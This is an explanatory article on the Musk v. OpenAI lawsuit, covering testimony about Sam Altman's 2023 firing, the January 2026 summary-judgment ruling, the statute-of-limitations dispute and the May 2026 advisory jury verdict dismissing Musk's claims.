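- He wrote that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. This also came from Murati, and he didn't ask Brockman.
- He accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer, thought about safety board review. He didn't speak to Kwon, and didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review.
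- He wrote that Altman had set Murati against Daniela Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Murati was his source for that too.

Asked why he hadn't spoken to the people he named, Sutskever said it didn't occur to him. He had "fully believed" Murati. The memo suggested that the directors talk to other staff, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he didn't know whether anyone had.

Sutskever did have some direct knowledge. He said Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another leading researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Dario Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. He admitted he didn't know them precisely, but they seemed unfair to him, and he thought Altman should have refused outright.

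These admissions weaken the memo a good deal as independent evidence. The screenshots McCauley remembered about GPT-4 Turbo were probably the ones in the memo, in which case all three witnesses' accounts of that incident rest on Murati's. Sutskever did not withdraw his conclusion, however. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but when Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no. He had reasons to be kinder to Altman than he was, since he still owned a stake in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying for his lawyers.

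### Murati's testimony in January and in May

Murati's answers got little attention in January 2026, and most of what the public knew then about her part in the firing came from Sutskever. Heath's selection includes none of her answers, only a 2022 text exchange in which she objected to hurrying out a release in response to a similar model that a competitor, Stability AI, was about to publish.

The jury saw Mira Murati's testimony on video on 6 May. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the safety board. When asked whether he was telling the truth, as she understood it, she said "No", as Peters reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (2026). She had checked with Kwon and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", so to be safe she made sure the model went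 through the review.

Murati's testimony is first-hand evidence of what Altman and Kwon each told her, and it is much better evidence than the memo's version. She didn't claim to have heard what Kwon told Altman, so it remains unclear whether Altman lied or had misunderstood him. Sutskever couldn't say whether the model went through the safety board, but Murati could. Assuming it was GPT-4 Turbo, as the memo suggests, it did, although she was the one who made sure of it.

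Murati described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related". She said he undermined her, set executives against each other and told people what they wanted to hear, and that problems continued after he returned. She had criticised his management more than a year before the firing, so she can't have invented these complaints afterwards to justify it. In a document dated 30 September 2022, which she apparently shared with Altman, she wrote that constant panic about projects and people "generates chaos and churn", and asked him to bring his concerns to her directly.

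But she also criticized the board. In the same video, she said that it had not followed a trustworthy process, that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", and that she had wanted Altman back.

### The days after the firing

Sutskever testified that on Saturday 18 November, or possibly the Sunday, Toner told the other directors on a board call about a proposal for Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He didn't know whether she or Anthropic had made the first approach. He then joined a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, among others. Anthropic's side was excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly.

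Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal. He remembered the other directors as much more supportive, especially Toner. He was on both calls, but he was recalling a chaotic weekend almost two years later. OpenAI's lawyer clearly wanted to suggest that Toner was close to Anthropic. She asked about Toner's past association with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and its link to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. She also asked about an article Toner had published the month before the firing, which Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. He thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish it, and had at one point supported removing Toner from the board. Sutskever didn't say that Toner fired Altman to help Anthropic, and none of this establishes that she did.

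That same weekend, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but his answer at that point was "definitely" no.

By then Murati was dealing with both sides. Between Sunday evening and Monday morning, she and Altman exchanged 78 text messages about whether he could return. When he asked if things were going well or badly, she answered "Sam this is very bad", which later inspired many memes, according to Fortune (2026). She told him the directors had taken her through "all the reasons" why he couldn't be chief executive. She had supplied many of those reasons herself, but nothing in Field's account of the messages suggests she told him so.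 She also wrote to Nadella that she was not putting her name on something, apparently the board's statement defending the firing. On Monday she told Microsoft's Kevin Scott that they were close to getting the board to resign. Her signature was the first on the employees' letter.

Toner was scathing about this. She testified that her conversations with Murati had been a significant factor in the decision, and that Murati then seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team. She said Murati was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and didn't realise "that she was the wind". Toner has a reason to blame someone else for the board's failure. A more charitable reading is that Murati wanted Altman to manage better and never asked the board to fire him. That reading is harder to accept given Sutskever's trial testimony that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time".

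Sutskever signed the employees' letter too. Asked in his deposition why he had withdrawn his support for the firing, he said, "Because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed." He hadn't expected the staff to feel strongly either way. He also called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

Musk's lawyer suspected that money had played a part in Sutskever's change of mind. Heath inferred the $4 billion figure for Sutskever's vested shares from Lightcap's texts, not from testimony. Lightcap was using round numbers during a crisis, so the real figure could easily have been much higher or lower. Sutskever testified that on the Saturday after the firing he was not concerned about losing his equity. Still, his very large holding would have lost much of its value if the staff had left. Fear for the company and fear for his shares would have led him to the same decision, so we can't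 tell from his change of mind which mattered more to him.

### The outside review and Altman's reply

After Altman's return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing. Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw the investigation. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. According to the summary, the firm found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down. It found that the board had acted within its discretion, but without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal and that concerns about product safety or security had not caused the firing.

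That last finding seems to conflict with McCauley's testimony, since half of her incidents involved safety review, but the two are compatible if the directors cared about those incidents mainly as examples of Altman misleading people. Toner's evidence supports this reading. She said that no single action had led to the firing, and described a pattern of behaviour that included problems with "honesty and candor". The finding about the lack of a full inquiry fits Sutskever's admission that he had checked almost nothing.

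The witnesses disagreed about how independent the review was. McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial about Altman, who had proposed him as a director before the crisis. She also recalled, with some hesitation, hearing from D'Angelo that Taylor had raised his many connections to Altman when D'Angelo interviewed him. Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt Taylor or Summers, but said he was too removed from the review to judge it.

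At trial, Altman answered in general terms, saying under cross-examination, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." He could not cite the review as support because Gonzalez Rogers had largely granted Musk's request to exclude it. Witnesses could say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers, but defence witnesses could not say that a prominent firm had investigated independently. The judge also saw no basis for admitting the press release about the results. The jury did hear about the investigation from Zilis, whom Musk's lawyers had called as a witness. She complained that the law firm had not told the public what really happened.

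## The January 2026 ruling and the jury's verdict

On 15 January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers sent all four of Musk's claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman to trial, along with one of his three claims against Microsoft. She found only that the two sides disagreed about facts that mattered, not that anyone had deceived Musk or broken a promise.

The judge did not rely on the testimony about Altman's firing in her ruling. In FindLaw's copy, she cites mostly emails, contracts and Brockman's notes, with short passages from six depositions. She cited Brockman's deposition only alongside his notes, and Nadella's only once, on the terms of the 2019 deal. She relied much more on Musk's answers about the conditions he had put on his gifts, whether he had believed the founders, and when he realised what they were doing.

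| Claim | Against | Ruling in January | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | Sent to trial | Jury found it too late |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | Sent to trial | Jury found it too late |
| Fraud | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | Sent to trial | Musk dropped it before trial |
| Constructive fraud | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | Sent to trial | Musk dropped it before trial |
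| Aiding and abetting a breach of duty | Microsoft | Sent to trial | Judge dismissed it after the verdict |
| Interference with a contract | Microsoft | Rejected | Ended in January |
| Unjust enrichment | Microsoft | Rejected as a separate claim | Ended in January |

### Whether Musk could sue

OpenAI argued that Musk had no right to enforce a charitable trust, whatever the founders had promised him. Until 1964, only California's attorney general could enforce one. That year the California Supreme Court extended the right to people with a "sufficient special interest", such as trustees, though it still wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits by the public.

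It was less clear whether a donor had such an interest. American judges often follow the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of trust law. Its 1959 version said that a settlor, the person who creates a trust, could not sue to enforce it, but its 2012 version says that a settlor can. OpenAI said California had never adopted the change. Gonzalez Rogers replied that the state's courts regularly use the newer version, and that one of them had let a donor sue in 2005, before it appeared. In that case, UCLA had accepted money for a professorship in heart and chest surgery and then failed to appoint a qualified person. The case helps Musk on the right to sue, but the UCLA donor had a contract setting out the conditions, while Musk had to prove his from emails and his own testimony.

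OpenAI's other argument was that Musk had given up any legal interest in the money before OpenAI received it, because he gave it through donor-advised funds. Such a fund doesn't have to follow the donor's advice, and the donor can't take the money back. Musk's agreements with Vanguard and Fidelity described his contributions as "unconditional and irrevocable". OpenAI relied on a 2022 appeal ruling against Philip Pinkert, who had sued the company running his fund for charging excessive fees. Pinkert lost because he had never reserved a right to advise on the money that paid the fees.

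Gonzalez Rogers thought Musk's case was different. He was suing the charity that ultimately received the money, and he relied on his right to recommend a recipient, which he had used. Nobody could identify a time when the funds or YC.org had failed to pass his money on. She added that OpenAI's position would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

Her answer still doesn't make it obvious how the money could reach OpenAI with Musk's conditions attached if he gave it to Vanguard and Fidelity without any. Another judge could well see this point differently. The ruling is more convincing on why an intermediary shouldn't automatically prevent a donor from suing.

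### Whether there was a trust

Musk also had to show that his gifts had created a trust. OpenAI argued that the two conditions he described, openness and nonprofit status, added nothing to an ordinary gift because they matched what OpenAI already said about itself. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, pointing out that a donation to a research hospital "to support medical research" creates a trust even though the hospital does medical research anyway. By the same reasoning, a donor could require an open-source nonprofit to remain open-source and nonprofit. The question of whether Musk had done so was left for trial.

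The trial evidence on whether Musk set conditions on his gift was mixed. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes 2015 texts in which Altman asked Musk for $30 million over five years. Musk replied that they should discuss governance, because he didn't want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction". Weeks later, Altman told Musk that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit. Musk clearly cared how OpenAI would be run, but asking to discuss governance is weaker than setting conditions on a gift.

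The judge's instructions to the jury may also have made this slightly harder for Musk. According to Piedmont Exedra's *In the hands of humans* (2026), her example of a specific purpose was medical research "on a particular disease", a narrower example than the one in her January ruling. Developing AI safely and openly for everyone's benefit sounds more like medical research in general than research on one disease.

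### Fraud and reliance

To prove fraud, Musk needed to show that Altman or Brockman knowingly made a false statement to him, intending him to rely on it, and that he reasonably did so and suffered a loss. Constructive fraud required a special duty of loyalty instead of intent to deceive. Musk said the trust created that duty, so the judge sent this claim to trial with the trust claim.

On intent, the judge wrote that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" that he meant to deceive Musk about the nonprofit, which was all Musk needed at that stage. When she quoted Brockman's worry about having been dishonest, she included the words "just without him", which Musk's lawyers had omitted. But she left out the lines in which Brockman drafted something more candid to tell Musk, which are the strongest evidence against her reading.

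The dates also weaken the notes as evidence of fraud, which depends on what a person intends when making a promise. Brockman wrote the most damaging notes in November 2017, about seven weeks after the September assurances, so they are only indirect evidence of what he intended in September. They are better evidence of what he intended when he wrote his January 2018 email, but his assurance there was less firm than those in September. He promised only that OpenAI would "try our best" to remain a nonprofit.

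OpenAI objected that Musk had already made most of his donations by the time of these statements. He gave just under $10 million, about a quarter of his total, after leaving the board. Gonzalez Rogers said the timing could affect his damages or the deadline for suing, but not whether the statements were false.

The evidence on reliance came largely from Musk's deposition. He testified that in 2017 he "started to suspect that he was being swindled", after which he stopped his quarterly payments. He also said he had begun to suspect the others really wanted a "closed-source maximum-profit entity". OpenAI argued that someone who thought this couldn't have been relying on the others' assurances.

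Musk answered that they had persuaded him. He testified that he agreed to continue funding OpenAI once he "understood what the forward structure was", and he kept paying its rent until 14 September 2020. The judge accepted that a person can suspect something without knowing it, and that a jury should decide whether Musk had reasonably trusted the reassurances. That seems right for a summary judgment motion, though the end of the quarterly payments suggests that the reassurances only partly persuaded him.

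### The claims against Microsoft

The judge rejected Musk's claim for interference with a contract because he conceded at the January hearing that the claim depended on the unwritten contract he had stopped suing over. She rejected the separate unjust enrichment claim because he had no evidence that Microsoft had received anything directly from him. He could still ask for Microsoft's gains as a remedy if he won on aiding and abetting.

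For that claim, Musk had to prove that Microsoft actually knew OpenAI was breaching a duty and gave it substantial help. A jury could infer that knowledge from the circumstances, but suspicion alone would not be enough. Gonzalez Rogers relied on Scott's 2018 email about OpenAI's donors, the notes of the October 2020 meeting, and evidence that Microsoft's executives knew about Musk's donations, OpenAI's mission and the plan to remove the nonprofit from control.

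Microsoft pointed out that no witness had testified to anyone telling the company about a duty to Musk, and that OpenAI had assured it in the agreements for all three investments that it was not breaching any obligation to others. The judge said this contradicted Musk's evidence but did not negate it. Still, Scott was only wondering what the donors knew, and this was probably the weakest claim the judge allowed to proceed.

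### What Musk knew, and when

Musk sued OpenAI on 5 August 2024. The three-year limit on the trust and fraud claims reached back to 5 August 2021, and the two-year limit on the unjust enrichment claim reached back to 5 August 2022. The shorter limit applied because Musk's lawyers had conceded that the unjust enrichment claim was based on quasi-contract, where a court treats two parties as if they had made an agreement so that one can't unfairly keep a benefit.

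If Musk first had reason to know of the wrong in December 2021, for example, his trust claim was on time and his unjust enrichment claim was late. The table shows the main events on this timeline.

| Date | Event | Time before Musk sued OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Musk begins to suspect a swindle | About 7 years |
| 31 August 2018 | Altman sends him draft terms for OpenAI LP | 5 years 11 months |
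| 11 March 2019 | OpenAI announces OpenAI LP | Almost 5 years 5 months |
| September 2020 | Musk posts that Microsoft has "essentially captured" OpenAI | Nearly 4 years |
| **5 August 2021** | **Earliest date for the trust and fraud claims** | **3 years** |
| **5 August 2022** | **Earliest date for unjust enrichment** | **2 years** |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion | About 18 months |

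Only the last event fell within either limit, so Musk had to show that none of the earlier ones had given him enough reason to sue.

Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually. He didn't answer the email with the 2018 terms, or the one with a draft of the March 2019 announcement. The second email said the company's investors "should never expect a profit", which gave little sign that the charity was ending. Musk called the public announcements "bare bones" and the profit cap "illusory", and OpenAI had no evidence that Altman told him how high the cap was or how much the nonprofit had transferred.

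OpenAI argued that Musk knew enough by 2019 at the latest. On the day OpenAI announced its for-profit arm, Musk asked Altman to make it explicit that Musk had "no financial interest in the for-profit arm of OpenAI". He plainly knew the arm existed, but he had discussed such an arm himself in 2017, so he wouldn't necessarily have concluded from its existence that anyone had broken a promise. In January the judge found enough of a dispute to leave the question to a jury.

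His posts of September 2020 were harder to explain. After a report that Microsoft had exclusively licensed GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, Musk wrote that this seemed like "the opposite of open". By his own account, openness was one of the two conditions of his gifts, so he was publicly complaining that OpenAI had broken it. His remark about Microsoft having captured OpenAI comes close to the same complaint about the other condition. A three-year limit running from those posts would have expired in September 2023, before his first lawsuit in February 2024 and almost a year before he filed this one.

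The Ringer (2026) reported that Musk described three "phases" at trial in which he gradually realised that the founders were making money from OpenAI, the last beginning around 2022. He said that Microsoft's investments in 2019 and 2021 hadn't troubled him, but that in the 2023 deal the defendants "stole the charity". Molo called that deal a "horse of a different color" in his closing argument. It was much larger than the earlier investments and gave Microsoft more rights to OpenAI's technology. Accounts differ on whether Musk dated his realisation to late 2022 or to 2023. Both are after August 2022, so either date would have made his claims timely if the jury had believed that he had no earlier reason to sue.

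The cutoff for Microsoft was slightly later, 14 November 2021, because Musk didn't sue it until 14 November 2024. Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, repeatedly cited the September 2020 post to argue that Musk had known enough well before then. Piedmont Exedra noted that this defence was awkward, because the companies said both that they had done nothing wrong and that Musk should have noticed the wrong years earlier. But a defendant can consistently deny a claim and say that the plaintiff had all the facts behind it long ago.

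### From the ruling to the trial

In a March pretrial order, Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to let Musk show the jury posts from May 2024 in which a former OpenAI executive explained why he had left the company. Musk hoped the posts would help him with the deadline, and said they tended to show that he couldn't have discovered the change sooner. Gonzalez Rogers pointed out that Musk had already said he reached that conclusion, and hired lawyers to investigate, in 2023.

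Musk dropped his fraud claims on 25 April, two days before jury selection, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. He no longer had to prove that Brockman or Altman intended to deceive him, or that he relied on what they said. This made Brockman's notes less important legally, although Molo still used them to attack Brockman's motives.

Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* reported that shortly before the trial the judge also decided to hear liability first and remedies later. The jury would be advisory, so she could accept or reject its verdict, and she alone would decide any remedy. Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, was ready to testify that 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value came from Musk's contributions. He based this partly on Musk's share of OpenAI's funding before Musk left in 2018. The judge found that Wazzan had adequately explained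 his method, but said the question wasn't whether she agreed with it.

The judge limited what the trial covered about the dangers of AI. Before the trial, she excluded the opinion of Musk's expert Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that the risks could become catastrophic, but allowed him to testify that AI could be misused or malfunction and that companies had strong incentives to pursue it anyway. During the trial, the two sides accused each other of not caring about safety. Some jurors also asked about safety, but she didn't let the lawyers answer. She said there might one day be a trial about AI harming humanity, but "that is not this trial".

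### The verdict

The trial began on 27 April. The jurors heard more than 20 witnesses over 11 days, and the judge gave them 17 pages of instructions on 14 May. They started deliberating on 18 May and reached a unanimous verdict in less than two hours.

The verdict form had eight questions, starting with the filing deadline, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026). Question 1 was whether the statute of limitations barred the trust claim, and Question 3 was whether it barred the unjust enrichment claim. The jury answered yes to both. The form's instructions were then to skip everything else, as Chakraborty explains in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*. Both sides had agreed to the form in advance, and its order largely explains why the jurors finished so quickly.

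The jury therefore never decided whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether anyone had breached it, or whether Microsoft had helped with a breach. It also did not reach two other defences. One was laches, an unreasonable delay in suing that harms the defendant. The other was "unclean hands", meaning that the plaintiff's own misconduct should prevent him from winning. OpenAI based that defence on Musk's efforts to hire its staff for a rival AI business.

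The jurors didn't have to say which event should have alerted Musk, and they may not have agreed on one. They only had to find that he knew, or should have known, about a possible claim before August 2021. Their finding that he sued too late did not establish that the defendants had done what he accused them of. Musk, who called the result a "calendar technicality," therefore went too far when he said of the alleged theft that "the only question is WHEN they did it!"

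### The dismissal and the remaining claims

Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict immediately, saying "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," according to Michigan Public (2026). She dismissed the trust and unjust enrichment claims as untimely and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding". She also dismissed the claim against Microsoft, which the jury had not reached. Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* explains that Microsoft couldn't be liable for helping with a breach of trust once the trust claim had failed.

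This didn't contradict her January ruling, for which she had to assume that a jury might believe Musk about when he understood what was happening. By May the jury had heard him questioned about it, and she was free to weigh the evidence herself.

The judge dismissed the claims orally and told the parties that a brief written ruling would follow. That ruling matters more than it would after an ordinary jury trial because the jury was advisory. Advisory juries are rare, and their verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court, the law professor Shari Diamond said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026). Under federal procedure the judge must make her own findings of fact, and an appeals court would review those findings.

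Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult. The date by which Musk should have known about his claims is a question of fact, and appeal courts overturn a trial judge's factual findings only when they are clearly wrong. He would probably have a better chance if he could show that the judge had applied the wrong legal test for when the time limit began.

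The verdict also left the second phase of the lawsuit undecided. In January, that phase consisted of nine claims by Musk and xAI, seven under competition law and the others for unfair competition and false advertising. OpenAI had two counterclaims, for unfair competition and for interfering with its business prospects. While such claims are open, a party ordinarily can't appeal a partial decision unless the judge enters a separate final judgment on it.
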